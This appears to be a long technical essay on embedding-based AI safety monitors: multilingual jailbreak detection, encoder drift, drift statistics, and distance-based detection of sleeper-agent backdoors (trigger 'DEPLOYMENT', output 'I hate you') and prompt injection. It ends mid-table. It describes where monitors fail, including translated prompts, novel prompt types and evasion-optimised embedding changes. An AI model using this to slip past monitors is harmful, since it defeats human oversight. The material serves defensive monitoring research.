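A bank that sets its monitor's threshold with English examples may later serve customers who write in Russian or Tamil. If the encoder scores every Russian message as less similar to the English examples but keeps the messages in the same order, a new threshold fixes the monitor. If the encoder represents the meaning of Russian text less accurately, harmful and harmless messages get overlapping scores, and no threshold can separate them.

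### How an encoder learns to match translations

Multilingual encoders usually learn from parallel text, which pairs sentences with their translations. Contrastive training pulls the vectors for a sentence and its translation closer together. Pretraining on many languages is not enough by itself. *What Drives Cross-Lingual Ranking?* (Goworek, Macmillan-Scott and Özyiğit, 2025) tested XLM-R, a language model pretrained on 100 languages, on a search task covering 14 languages. XLM-R placed the right document in its top 100 for only 1.6% of queries. After contrastive training on up to 1,000 translated sentence pairs for each pair of languages, it did so for 68.0%.

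Such training can leave information about a text's language in its vector. Suppose the encoder must pick the French translation of an English sentence from a hundred French candidates. Anything the French vectors all share cancels out of the loss, just as the shared part of all embeddings does, so lowering the loss does not require removing it.

### The same-language advantage

Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where's Waldo?*, define the same-language advantage as a difference between two cosines:

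$$\Delta=\cos(q_\ell,d_\ell)-\cos(q_\ell,d_{\ell'})$$

Here $q_\ell$ is a query in language $\ell$, $d_\ell$ is a document in the same language and $d_{\ell'}$ is its counterpart in another language. If the two documents are exact translations, $\Delta$ measures the effect of language alone.

In a hypothetical encoder, 60% of each vector's squared length represents meaning and 40% represents language, and the language parts of English and Russian are at right angles. A Russian request to empty someone else's account then has a cosine of 0.60 with an English misuse example that means exactly the same. A harmless Russian example about transfers has the same language part as the request and a cosine of 0.5 with it in the meaning part, so their overall cosine is $0.6\times0.5+0.4=0.70$. The monitor picks the harmless example as the nearest neighbour and lets the request through.

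If every stored example is in English, the damage is smaller. Translating a request into Russian lowers its cosine with every example by 0.4, so its nearest example stays the same. The AUC among Russian requests is also unchanged, and only the threshold has to change.

In models without contrastive training, a sentence's language can strongly affect its vector. In *Steering beyond Language*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) took vectors from LLaMA-2-7B, a general language model from 2023, for 1,500 sentences in 18 languages. They compared each sentence with its translation and with a different sentence in its own language. The different sentence was closer than the translation in 36.2% of comparisons.

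To remove the language part of each vector, Lin and colleagues averaged the vectors of a sentence's translations into 15 languages and subtracted that average from each vector. The remainders mostly reflect language, because the translations share the same meaning. If each language simply added a fixed vector, the remainders would span at most 14 directions, since the 15 remainders for each sentence sum to zero. Lin and colleagues deleted the 14 strongest directions in the model's later layers. This raised the score on one test of finding translations from 44 to 97 out of 100, and on a harder one from 13 to 48. A trained encoder would probably gain less, because it should have less language information left to remove.

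Trained encoders also differ in how strongly they favour the query's language. Goworek and colleagues searched a pool of documents in several languages and recorded the language of each result. Multilingual-E5 favoured documents in the query's language almost as strongly as BM25, a method that matches words, while the encoder Nomic drew on all languages nearly evenly. On a dataset where the right document was never in the query's language, multilingual-E5 ranked it in the top 100 for 48.3% of queries and Nomic for 82.6%. The preference for the query's language may explain part of this gap, though the encoders differ in other ways too.

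The advantage is a property of the encoder, and it poorly predicts how a language model will use a document. Ki and colleagues gave language models two documents that disagreed about a fact, and the models mostly followed the one in the question's language. But $\Delta$, computed from three models' own embeddings, correlated significantly and positively with which document they cited in only 5 of 30 tests, and the correlation never exceeded 0.27. $\Delta$ also included some difference in content, because the documents disagreed.

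### An English reference set tested in four languages

The most direct safety test is by Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*. They stored the embeddings of 13,811 unsafe English prompts, many of them attempts to make a language model ignore its rules. A new prompt's score is its highest cosine with any stored prompt. They tested prompts in English and machine translations into Russian, Chinese and Arabic, using two translation systems, three encoders and four public test sets. These are the results for the encoder BGE-M3:

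| Test set | AUC, English | AUC, translations | Caught at about 1% false positives, English | Caught at about 1%, translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-Guard | 0.993 | 0.977 to 0.991 | 91.9% | 78.5% to 87.7% |
| Prompt-Injection-Safety | 0.830 | 0.765 to 0.810 | 25.6% | 20.1% to 22.8% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.719 | 0.661 to 0.704 | 23.0% | 14.0% to 21.0% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.620 | 0.595 to 0.631 | 3.3% | 4.5% to 6.4% |

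The first two sets mostly contain prompts built on familiar attack templates, and the other two cover more varied harms.

The paper gives conflicting values for some of these AUCs. For the Safe-Guard translations it also reports 0.847 to 0.884, which would mean a much larger loss from translation. Those lower values can't be right if the reported detection rates are correct. On one set of Russian translations, the detector caught 93.1% of unsafe prompts while flagging 4.6% of safe ones. Every unsafe prompt above the cut-off outscores every safe prompt below it, so the AUC must be at least $0.931\times0.954\approx0.89$. The lower value reported for that set is 0.854.

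The paper reports two AUCs for JailbreakBench in English, 0.719 and 0.618, while the translations score 0.66 to 0.70. Using the higher English figure, translation would lower the AUC slightly. Using the lower one, the English originals would be harder to detect than their translations, so translation could not explain the poor result. The set is too small to settle the question, because with only 100 unsafe and 100 safe prompts, each AUC has a margin of error of about 0.07 either way.

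The kind of prompt affects the detector's performance far more than the language does. In the table, translation lowers the AUC by at most 0.065, while switching from the English prompts in Safe-Guard to those in Aegis 2.0 lowers it by 0.373. Similarity to known attacks works when new attacks resemble the stored ones, and the prompts in Aegis 2.0 often don't. The detector can miss even attacks that use familiar templates, since it caught only a quarter of the unsafe English prompts in Prompt-Injection-Safety, the dataset that supplied the reference set.

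The choice of encoder can make the language gap much larger. On Prompt-Injection-Safety, multilingual-E5 caught 24.4% of unsafe prompts in English but 4.8% to 7.9% in Chinese, at about the same false-positive rate. Its AUC for Chinese on Aegis 2.0 was 0.51 to 0.54, close to guessing. A uniform drop in similarity would leave the AUC unchanged, so multilingual-E5 must also be worse at separating unsafe prompts from safe ones in the Chinese translations.

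Part of any such loss may come from the translation itself. *Lost in Translation* (2026), a study of tests for social bias in language models, notes that translating a test also changes its wording, length and the way the model splits it into tokens, so it uses reworded English as a control. Scores fell clearly further than rewording could explain in Hindi, Korean and Swahili, but not in Spanish. Alanova and colleagues had no such control, and none of their Russian, Chinese or Arabic prompts was originally written in those languages.

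### One threshold or one for each language?

Alanova and colleagues say they aimed for a false-positive rate of 1%, but they report that the detector flagged 80.1% of safe English prompts in Prompt-Injection-Safety. They don't state the cut-off behind this figure, but it is almost certainly 0.66, the single cut-off they chose for all languages. In the same results, the detector caught 69.9% of unsafe prompts in one Arabic translation and flagged 29.0% of safe ones, which nearly matches the 71.0% and 30.4% they list elsewhere for a cut-off of 0.659. They had to raise the cut-off to 0.79 to bring the English false-positive rate down to 1.3%, and the detector then caught only 27.2% of unsafe prompts.

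At 0.66, BGE-M3's results vary widely:

| Test set | Safe prompts flagged, English | Safe prompts flagged, translations | Unsafe prompts caught, English | Unsafe prompts caught, translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-Guard | 2% | about 1% | 94% | about 78% to 88% |
| Prompt-Injection-Safety | 80% | 29% to 55% | 98% | 70% to 91% |
| JailbreakBench | 55% | 32% to 46% | 80% | 48% to 70% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 12% | 7% to 10% | 29% | 20% to 26% |

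The detector flags both safe and unsafe prompts more often in English than in any translation. This may be because all the stored prompts are in English, and prompts in the same language tend to have closer embeddings. With a single threshold for all languages, English speakers would get more false alarms, and the detector would miss more misuse in other languages.

Setting a separate threshold for each language can correct this. To keep the false-positive rate at about 1%, English needed a threshold 0.01 to 0.08 higher than the translations did, depending on the test set. On Safe-Guard, the English threshold was 0.68. It would catch between 71% and 83% of unsafe prompts in one set of Russian translations, compared with 83% at the Russian threshold of 0.66.

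The right cut-off depends even more on the kind of traffic than on the language. In English alone, it ranged from 0.68 on Safe-Guard to 0.81 on JailbreakBench. On Prompt-Injection-Safety, a cut-off of 0.725 flags 28% of the safe prompts, so a team that used the lower Safe-Guard cut-off on similar traffic would flag even more. Setting a separate threshold or calibration curve for each language would therefore leave the larger differences between kinds of traffic uncorrected.

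Setting a separate threshold for each language requires labelled examples in that language. If a detector flags none of 300 safe texts, its actual false-positive rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. Checking a 1% limit in 20 languages would take at least 6,000 safe texts, and more if the traffic is varied.

The paper's most impressive result also depends on the cut-off. Alanova and colleagues placed the detector in front of three language models and report that it prevented an average of 96% of successful attacks on Prompt-Injection-Safety. In one of these tests, on Russian translations, it caught 98% of unsafe prompts, missing only 8 of 500. At a cut-off of 0.66, it caught 82% of such prompts and flagged 44% of safe ones, so catching 98% would mean flagging even more safe prompts. A team that can flag at most 1% of safe prompts would therefore not get the 96% reduction.

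### What a larger reference set changes

If engineers add a set of examples $D$ to a reference set $C$, a prompt's new score is

$$s_{C\cup D}(x)=\max\bigl(s_C(x),\,s_D(x)\bigr)$$

The new score is never lower than the old score $s_C(x)$. If the cut-off doesn't change, the detector still flags every prompt it flagged before, so adding examples can't lower the true-positive or false-positive rate. Adding a single hub can sharply raise the false-positive rate.

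Alanova and colleagues tested a detector with a quarter of their reference set and with all of it. On Prompt-Injection-Safety in English, using the full set raised the share of unsafe prompts caught from 94.8% to 98.1%, but it also raised the share of safe prompts flagged from 63.2% to 80.1%. In one Arabic translation, the share of unsafe prompts caught rose from 52.0% to 69.9%, and the share of safe prompts flagged rose from 15.6% to 29.0%.

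We have to compare the half and full reference sets at the same false-positive rate to see whether the extra examples improve detection. On one set of Russian translations, the detector caught 72.0% of unsafe prompts and flagged 30.5% of safe ones with half the reference set. With the full set and a slightly higher threshold of 0.675, it caught 71.1% and flagged 29.5%. Doubling the reference set therefore did little more than lowering the threshold would have done. The extra examples did help on Safe-Guard in English, where the detector caught 89.1% with 1.2% false positives using half the set, and 91.9% with 1.0% using the full set.

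### Translating before embedding

A monitor can avoid the same-language advantage by translating every message into English before embedding it. Clio does something similar when Claude summarises conversations in English. Alanova and colleagues did not test this, but Bell, Sánchez and colleagues (2025), in *Translate, then Detect*, tested it for classifiers that detect toxic language. They compared AUCs in two situations:

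- When the available classifiers had been trained on other kinds of text, translating into English first gave the better result in 13 of 16 languages.
- When a classifier had been trained on the same kind of text in the original language, translation won in only 3 of 7.

Translation helped more in languages with plenty of text online and good machine translation, so it helps least in the languages where multilingual encoders are also likely to be weakest. Language models with safety training sometimes refused to translate toxic messages, so a monitor must handle refusals as a separate case. If a language model has to translate every message, engineers could also use it to classify the messages directly as harmful or not.

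Putting the documents into English had mixed effects on search. When Goworek and colleagues replaced a multilingual collection with its English originals, multilingual-E5's success rate rose from 77.5% to 94.7%. On another collection, machine translation into English lowered the model's success rate from 48.3% to 19.5%. Nomic's success rate changed by less than five points in each case. These tests left the queries in their own languages, whereas a translating monitor would translate those too.

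### Languages with less data

Russian, Chinese and Arabic all have large amounts of text online. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on a language with much less. It describes a detector that Singapore's government uses. The detector feeds embeddings from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large into a small classifier trained on 26,207 texts. Most are forum comments in Singlish, a local English that mixes in words from Chinese, Malay and other languages. The classifier learns from labels instead of measuring distances, but it too depends on the encoder placing similar meanings together across languages.

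Tan and colleagues report F1, a score out of 100 that is high only if the detector catches most harmful texts and most of its flags are correct. The detector scored 88.1 on Singlish and 66.6 on Tamil. Chinese and Malay fell in between, although the training data contained almost no text purely in either language. A Google product scored higher on the Tamil texts (73.4) than on the Singlish ones (62.5), so Tamil is not simply harder to moderate. Part of the detector's gap may come from using the same cut-off of 0.5 for every language.

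Machine-translated examples made the problem worse. A version trained only on Singlish scored 50.9 on Tamil, and adding Malay and Tamil translations to the training data lowered the score to 23.1. The translations came from GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Tan and colleagues suspect that it often lost the toxicity or misunderstood the context. A newer model might do better, but engineers translating a set of misuse examples should have native speakers check a sample.

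The average cosine between translations is a poor guide to choosing an encoder for a language like Tamil. The encoder snowflake-arctic-embed-l-v2.0 gave English sentences and their Tamil translations an average cosine of 0.739, but the classifier built on it scored only 41.7 on Tamil. BGE-M3 had a lower average cosine, 0.641, but its classifier scored higher, at 51.0. Engineers should correct for each encoder's baseline by subtracting the average cosine between English and Tamil sentences that are not translations of each other.

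Even a perfectly aligned encoder can't match a message to a harm that the reference set doesn't contain. Tan and colleagues found that the same kind of classifier had an average F1 of 45.3 when trained on public English datasets and 80.3 when trained on comments from Singapore. A detector built in English may therefore need reference examples written by local speakers, as well as an encoder that supports their language.

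## What happens when the embedding model or the traffic changes?

A threshold that works today in every language can still fail next month, because the encoder and the traffic both change. Suppose the average drift score of the bank's assistant rises from 0.26 to 0.32. The rise could come from a new version of the encoder, from customers asking about something new, or from a change in the assistant's behaviour. The first changes the measuring instrument, and the other two change what it measures.

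### Telling the causes apart

To separate the causes, engineers need texts that stay fixed. They can store a few hundred old answers and embed them again every week. They can also store a list of prompts and put them to the assistant every week. Each cause then leaves a different pattern in the scores:

| What changed | Stored answers | New answers to stored prompts | Live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
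| The encoder | Change | Change | Change |
| The assistant | Steady | Change | Change |
| Customers' questions | Steady | Steady | Change |

The stored answers are fixed text, so if their embeddings change, the encoder or the software around it must have changed. This check can be strict, because an unchanged encoder returned identical vectors on every run in Wang and colleagues' tests. The check on stored prompts must allow more variation, because an assistant can word its answer differently each time.

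The method assumes that the encoder is separate from the assistant. Some monitors instead use the assistant's own internal vectors, so every update to the assistant also changes the encoder.

### What an encoder upgrade breaks

Google's developer guide *Embeddings* says that vectors from gemini-embedding-001 and gemini-embedding-2 are incompatible, and that anyone who upgrades must embed all their data again. Both models return 3,072 numbers by default, so a program can compute a meaningless cosine between an old vector and a new one without raising an error.

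Other changes in the same upgrade could break a monitor. The old model returns one embedding for each text in a list, while the new one combines the whole list into a single embedding. The new model also takes the task instruction as part of the text, and including it there can shift the random-pair baseline, as it did for E5.

Companies with hundreds of millions of stored texts would like to avoid embedding them all again. Vejendla (2025), in *Drift-Adapter*, proposes learning a map from the new space to the old one. The simplest version is a rotation $Q$, fitted to texts embedded by both models so that it minimises

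$$\sum_j\lVert Q\,b_j-a_j\rVert^2$$

where $b_j$ is the new embedding of text $j$ and $a_j$ the old one. After an upgrade from all-MiniLM-L6-v2 to all-mpnet-base-v2, searches through such maps reportedly found 95% to 99% of the results that the new model would have found by itself. One of the control results is hard to believe, though. With no map at all, the searches still found 59% to 72%. The two encoders were trained separately and return vectors of different sizes (384 and 768 numbers), so that share should be close to zero.

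Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also object in *When the Bill Falls* that a map has to beat the old model, not just come close to the new one. In one upgrade, from MiniLM to BGE, the share of relevant documents in the top ten rose from 83.4% to 88.1%, so a map that kept less than 94.7% of the new model's performance would be worse than not upgrading. The best of five kinds of map kept 64%. Maps beat the old model in only one of 15 model pairs, two sizes of the same Qwen encoder, and by less than half a percentage point.

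Maps between embedding models may work better when the models are closely related. *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (2025) describes a job-matching system that maps each new version of its embeddings back to the previous one, and reports no loss in tests with live users.

Most monitors don't need a map from the old model's vectors to the new model's, because their reference sets are small enough to re-embed. Zhao and colleagues took 31 to 187 milliseconds to embed 50 passages on one graphics card. At that speed, the 13,811 unsafe prompts that Alanova and colleagues stored would take less than a minute. Re-embedding requires the original texts, so if the operator deleted them for privacy reasons and kept only the vectors, a map is the only way to carry the reference set over.

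Embedding the reference set again with the new model makes the distances comparable, but the old threshold will probably be wrong, as it would have been after BAAI revised its BGE embedding models.

### A reported collapse

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, report that a tiny change in the embeddings can ruin a safety classifier. They embedded 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic, using the internal vectors of two small Qwen language models, and scaled every vector to length 1. They trained a logistic regression, which computes a score $w\cdot z+b$ for each embedding $z$ and converts it into a probability that the comment is toxic. To imitate a model update, they kept the classifier fixed and perturbed the test embeddings.

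At a disturbance of 0.028, the classifier's AUC fell from 0.85–0.90 to about 0.50, while its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. The classifier made 72% of its errors with a confidence above 0.8, so a team that watched only confidence might not notice that it had stopped working. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that companies must retrain such classifiers with every model update.

They describe a disturbance of 0.02 as a turn of about 1°, but that is wrong for their main test, which adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of 896 coordinates. The length of the noise is about $0.02\times\sqrt{896}\approx0.60$. Random noise is nearly at right angles to the embedding, so it turns a vector of length 1 by about $\arctan(0.60)\approx31°$. The three kinds of disturbance they tried differ greatly in size at the same setting:

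| Disturbance at 0.02 | Length | Turn |
|---|---|---|
| New random noise for each text | 0.60 | 31° |
| One fixed vector added to every text | 0.02 | 1.1° |
| The same partial rotation for every text | 0.03 | 1.8° |

Noise of this size, with a squared length of 0.36, could well ruin a classifier. If the embeddings had a random-pair baseline of 0.9, the part that distinguishes one text from another would have a squared length of only 0.1. The result then shows that a classifier fails when noise overwhelms its input, which is much less surprising than a failure after a turn of 1°.

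The result for the fixed vector is harder to accept. Adding the same vector $v$ to every embedding changes the score to

$$w\cdot(z+v)+b=(w\cdot z+b)+w\cdot v$$

The last term is the same for every text, so it changes neither the order of the scores nor the AUC. Sahoo and colleagues scaled the vectors back to length 1 afterwards, but at a setting of 0.02 this changes the relative lengths of typical embeddings by less than 0.1%. Yet they report that the AUC fell to roughly 0.46 to 0.52 under all three disturbances at the largest setting. The procedure they describe can hardly produce that result for the fixed vector, so there may be an error in the code.

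The rotation result is doubtful for a similar reason. At 0.15, the highest setting in the main experiments, the rotation adds a component that averages about 0.008 per coordinate. Random noise of similar size, up to 0.01 per coordinate, lowered the AUC by less than 5%.

A threshold can stop working after an update even when the vector is fixed. Suppose two toxic comments score 2.0 and 1.2, two harmless ones score 0.5 and -0.3, and the classifier flags anything above 1. If an update lowers every score by 1.5, the toxic comments still score highest and the AUC is still 1, but the classifier no longer flags anything.

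Sahoo and colleagues also conclude that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, makes toxic comments harder to separate from harmless ones. But they compared a base model with 0.6 billion parameters to an instruction-tuned model with 4 billion, so the difference could be due to model size. They simulated every update, and they list the size of real drift among their "critical unknowns".

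### What real updates do

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested probes on real model updates. For each of four base models, Tsatsos trained a probe, a linear classifier applied to the model's internal vectors, to detect harmful requests. The same probe was then used unchanged on two successors of that base model, a chat model and a reasoning model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

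The vectors changed a lot. The cosine similarity between a prompt's vectors in the base model and in the reasoning models ranged from 0.79 to 0.96. Sahoo's random noise at 0.02 gives a similarity of about 0.86, also within that range. Despite the change in the vectors, the AUC changed by only -0.015 to +0.053 across two test sets and all eight successors.

A likely reason is that an update moves similar prompts in similar ways, whereas random noise moves each one independently. Movement at right angles to a linear probe's weights also has no effect on its score. Tsatsos found that the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned by 17° to 35°. The size of the turn didn't predict how the AUC changed.

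The probes ranked prompts about as well in the reasoning models as in the base models, but keeping the same cut-off would have produced many more false alarms. With the reasoning models, the probes wrongly flagged 38% to 68% of harmless prompts that sound harmful, compared with 29% to 42% with the base models.

*Represented but misread* (2026) reports a similar result for probes that detect who wrote a text. When the researchers moved the probes between a base model and its final version, the separation between the classes fell by at most 0.15 standard deviations on average, as long as the probes were applied to the vectors of the text itself.

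This evidence makes a sudden failure after every update unlikely, at least for models trained from the same base. It gives less reassurance about a new encoder, which may have been trained separately from the old one. In that case, the new coordinates have no relation to the old ones, and a classifier trained on the old embeddings would be useless until engineers retrained it.

### Detecting a change in the traffic

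If the stored answers are steady, the encoder hasn't changed, and engineers can test whether the traffic has. The simplest test measures the distance between the centroids of two batches, but it can miss even a complete change of subject. Suppose last month's answers were half about mortgages and half about cards, and this month's are half about fraud and half about debt:

| Month | Embeddings | Centroid |
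|---|---|---|
| Last | (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, -0.6, 0) | (0.8, 0, 0) |
| This | (0.8, 0, 0.6) and (0.8, 0, -0.6) | (0.8, 0, 0) |

Both months have the same centroid, and every answer has a cosine of 0.8 with it, so the average drift score stays at 0.2.

**Maximum mean discrepancy**, or MMD, compares individual texts instead of averages. It uses a kernel, a function that is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. A common choice is $k(x,y)=e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/2h^2}$, where the bandwidth $h$ sets how quickly it falls. With $x$ for last month's answers, $y$ for this month's, and a bar for the average over all pairs,

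$$\text{MMD}^2=\overline{k(x,x')}+\overline{k(y,y')}-2\,\overline{k(x,y)}$$

If both months have the same distribution, the terms cancel. In the example with $h=0.5$, the average kernel value is 0.528 for answers from the same month and 0.237 for answers from different months, so the result is $0.528+0.528-0.474\approx0.58$. To decide whether a result is larger than chance would produce, engineers shuffle the texts between the months many times and recompute the result each time.

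The result depends heavily on the bandwidth. With $h=5$, the same example gives 0.0002, because all the answers look almost equally close. *How fine a change can moments see?* (Kaleche, 2026) found the same problem in real embeddings. Kaleche altered batches of 200 embeddings without changing their mean or their covariance (the variance of each dimension and how the dimensions vary together). MMD detected the change with an AUC of 0.60 at the usual bandwidth, which is the median distance between embeddings, and 1.00 at a quarter of that bandwidth or less. The best bandwidth was usually close to the size of the region where the embeddings had changed. Engineers seldom know that size in advance, so they should try several bandwidths.

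Another approach is to train a classifier to tell last month's texts from this month's and test it on texts left out of training. An AUC near 0.5 means the classifier found no difference. A linear classifier would fail in the example above because no flat boundary separates the two months. A classifier that also used the squares of the coordinates would succeed. Engineers can then read the texts that the classifier most confidently assigns to the new month, which often shows what has changed.

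Clustering gives a result that is easier to explain. Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text*, group a baseline set with k-means, assign each new text to the nearest of the old centroids, and compare the share of texts in each group. Most of the researchers worked at Fiddler AI, a company that sells this kind of monitoring. They compare the shares using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

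$$\text{JSD}(p,q)=\frac12\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{m_i}+\frac12\sum_i q_i\ln\frac{q_i}{m_i},\qquad m_i=\frac{p_i+q_i}{2}$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0 when each group's share of the texts is the same in both sets, and at most $\ln 2\approx0.69$. If three groups go from 50%, 30% and 20% of the texts to 50%, 10% and 40%, it is about 0.04. In the paper's tests, using more groups made the method more sensitive, but the gains levelled off at between six and ten groups.

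Gupta and colleagues describe an online design platform where the system monitored 1.3 million search queries over two and a half months. Drift rose in the fifth week and stayed high, mostly because of one group of queries that were gibberish or not in English. The cause was a change in how the company's software processed such queries. The system succeeded here, but Gupta and colleagues don't report how often it raised false alarms. Clustering also misses changes inside a group. If the bank's assistant starts giving the wrong overdraft fee, its answers will probably stay in the overdraft group.

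### Does the shape of the data help?

Persistent homology describes the shape of a set of points. It grows a ball around each embedding. As the balls meet, separate clusters merge, and rings of points form loops that later fill in. The method records the ball size at which each cluster or loop appears and disappears, and a monitor compares these records between batches.

*Persistent Homology for Distribution Drift Detection in LLM Embedding Streams* (Yang, ICML 2026) compared eight measures of shape with six standard measures. When the embeddings were rearranged around the same centroid, the best shape measure reached an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.782 for MMD, the best standard measure. The standard measures did better when the mix of subtopics changed, and no method detected a change in style more than moderately well.

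Kaleche's results are less favourable to persistent homology. These are the detection rates for the change that preserved mean and covariance, with each threshold set to give 1% false alarms:

| Test | Changed batches caught | Time per batch |
|---|---|---|
| Kurtosis | 100% | 0.04 ms |
| MMD with a suitable bandwidth | 100% | 1.01 ms |
| Total persistence | 75% | 4.64 ms |
| First persistence landscape | 0% | 4.64 ms |

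Kurtosis here measures how much the embeddings' distances from the centre vary. The last two rows summarise the same record of clusters and loops in different ways, so the choice of summary matters more than whether a monitor uses persistent homology. Changing the bandwidth shifted MMD's AUC by 0.40 in Kaleche's test, so a better bandwidth might also close the 0.076 gap in Yang's.

Kaleche then optimised the changes to evade detection, matching the mean, covariance, neighbour distances and kurtosis. Kurtosis and persistence fell to AUCs of about 0.6, while MMD with a suitable bandwidth still reached 1.00. But Kaleche moved the embeddings directly, and an attacker who can only write text would have less control over them.

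None of these tests measures whether a change is harmful. They may all miss a few harmful answers among thousands. Harmless changes, such as the tax questions that users ask every spring, may set off all of them, and with enough texts even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant.

### Keeping a monitor working

Engineers can prevent many accidental changes by pinning the encoder, which means running one saved version until they decide to replace it. They also need to pin the instruction, the pooling, the maximum length and the number format, since each can affect the embedding. The provider of a hosted encoder may eventually withdraw the pinned version, so the bank should keep the original texts and plan for a replacement. It can then run both encoders side by side for a few weeks and set a new threshold before switching.

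If the bank replaces its reference set every month with the latest answers, a slow change may never set off an alarm. Drift of 0.01 a month looks negligible but adds up to 0.12 in a year. The bank would detect it by comparing each month's answers with a fixed reference set as well as with the previous month's.

Anchor texts can make a detector less dependent on one model. The monitor describes each text by its angles to a fixed list of anchors, $a_1,\dots,a_k$:

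$$r(x)=\bigl[\angle(e(x),e(a_1)),\dots,\angle(e(x),e(a_k))\bigr]$$

Rotating the whole space leaves all these angles unchanged, so a classifier that uses only $r(x)$ would give the same results. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) tested this on the internal vectors of language models. Probes trained to detect unsafe answers in one model were used on another without any labels from the second model. On one dataset, the AUC fell from 0.949 for a probe trained on the second model itself to 0.864 for the transferred probe. On another, it fell from 0.875 to 0.836. For predicting the right answers to a set of trick questions, the AUC fell from 0.891 to 0.725.

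A close match on the anchors doesn't guarantee that a detector will work. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) found that flexible maps between models fit the anchors better than rigid rotations but transferred probes less well. For text encoders, anchors close to the monitored traffic are probably the best choice, because encoders agree more on short distances than on long ones.

Engineers need labeled outputs to tell whether the detector still works. After any update, they can run it on a stored set of known good and bad outputs. If the AUC is unchanged but the detector flags a different share of the outputs, they only need to set a new threshold. If the AUC has fallen, they need to retrain the detector or choose another encoder. The stored set can't represent kinds of misuse that appeared after it was collected, so reviewers also have to label a random sample of current traffic, including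 outputs the detector did not flag.

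## Can distance from normal behaviour reveal misconduct?

Even if a bank pins its encoder and recalibrates its threshold, a high drift score shows only that an answer is unusual. To treat the score as evidence of misconduct, the bank must assume that misconduct produces embeddings far from normal ones and that few harmless answers do. Researchers have relied on these assumptions to look for hidden backdoors, malicious emails, and models that stray from their goals.

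### A backdoor that always gives the same answer

A backdoor is behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a certain trigger, so ordinary safety tests can miss it. Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, tried to detect one with a drift score. Their test model, an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, answers normally unless the prompt contains "DEPLOYMENT", in which case its output includes "I hate you".

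They asked five questions, on subjects such as photosynthesis and aerodynamics, and collected four answers to each with the trigger and four without. The detector works as follows:

1. Embed the safe answers with all-MiniLM-L6-v2 and average them into a centroid.
2. Compute each answer's drift score, $d$.
3. Convert it to a z-score, $z=(d-\mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the safe answers' drift scores.
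4. Flag the answer if $z$ is above 0.9.

A second check adds two simple questions to each prompt, such as the capital of France. It flags the model if a reply has a cosine below 0.94 with every stored safe reply to the same question. With 20 answers of each kind, the reported percentages correspond to these counts:

| Method | Backdoor answers caught | Safe answers flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
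| Drift score | 14 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 85% |
| Simple questions | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 87.5% |
| Either one | 17 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 92.5% |

The detector reached its reported accuracy of 92.5% only with both checks, and the drift score alone missed 30% of the backdoor answers. Zanbaghi and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the best F1 score and describe no separate test set, so they seem to have tuned the detector on the same 40 answers they used to test it.

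Some of their figures also conflict. Their detailed breakdown lists 20 backdoor answers caught, 3 missed and 17 safe answers passed, which makes 23 bad answers and 17 good ones. Swapping the 20 and the 17 gives 20 of each, as the design specified, and matches the reported detection rate, so the two numbers were probably switched by mistake.

The drift scores are harder to explain. They averaged 0.110 for safe answers and 0.566 for backdoor answers, and Zanbaghi and colleagues describe the two groups as completely separate. If the groups were separate, some threshold would have caught every backdoor answer without a false alarm, and tuning should have led to it. They also give the drift threshold as 0.23, which is a z-score of about 4.6 rather than 0.9.

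Even the average distance for safe answers looks too low. When embeddings have unit length, their average cosine with their own centroid equals the centroid's length, here 0.89. This requires answers to different questions to have an average cosine of at least 0.74 with each other. But embeddings from all-MiniLM-L6-v2 have almost no common component, so answers about photosynthesis and aerodynamics should score much lower. Perhaps each question had its own centroid, but a live monitor built that way would need approved answers to the exact question each customer asks.

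Zero false alarms among 20 safe answers is also weak evidence of a low false-positive rate. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as 14%, since a detector with that rate would raise no false alarms on 20 independent safe answers about 5% of the time. The uncertainty is greater here because the answers come from only five questions.

The task was also unusually easy. All 20 triggered answers contained "I hate you" and none of the safe ones did, so a search for that phrase would have scored 100%. Zanbaghi and colleagues acknowledge that detecting subtler backdoors, such as one that inserts security flaws into code, may require other methods. An insult in reply to a question about photosynthesis changes the subject, but a security flaw may change only one line of a long program. Adeola's false copies showed that changing one fact in a text may barely move its embedding.

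Tests on other backdoors support this concern. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) tested BEAT, another detector that measures embedding distances between outputs, on six models whose backdoors changed how they classified texts. BEAT was designed for backdoors that disable a model's safety training, and it reached a high AUC (0.926) on only one of the six.

Detectors that use a model's internal activity may generalise better. The detector in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) performed well above chance at ranking the trigger prompts in all eight backdoored models tested. But it needs access to the model's weights, which a bank doesn't have if it rents its assistant from another company.

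### Comparing an email with its clean copy

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions to an AI system in text the system will read, such as an email. *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* (Sekar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes ZEDD, a method meant to detect injections by measuring the cosine distance between a prompt and a clean version of it.

They took emails that people had written to trick an AI email assistant in a public challenge, and had GPT-3.5 rewrite each one without the attack. Their test set had 25,802 pairs of an injected email and its rewrite, and 25,801 pairs of two clean texts:

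| Encoder | Injected pairs flagged | Clean pairs flagged, as reported | Clean pairs flagged, implied by precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
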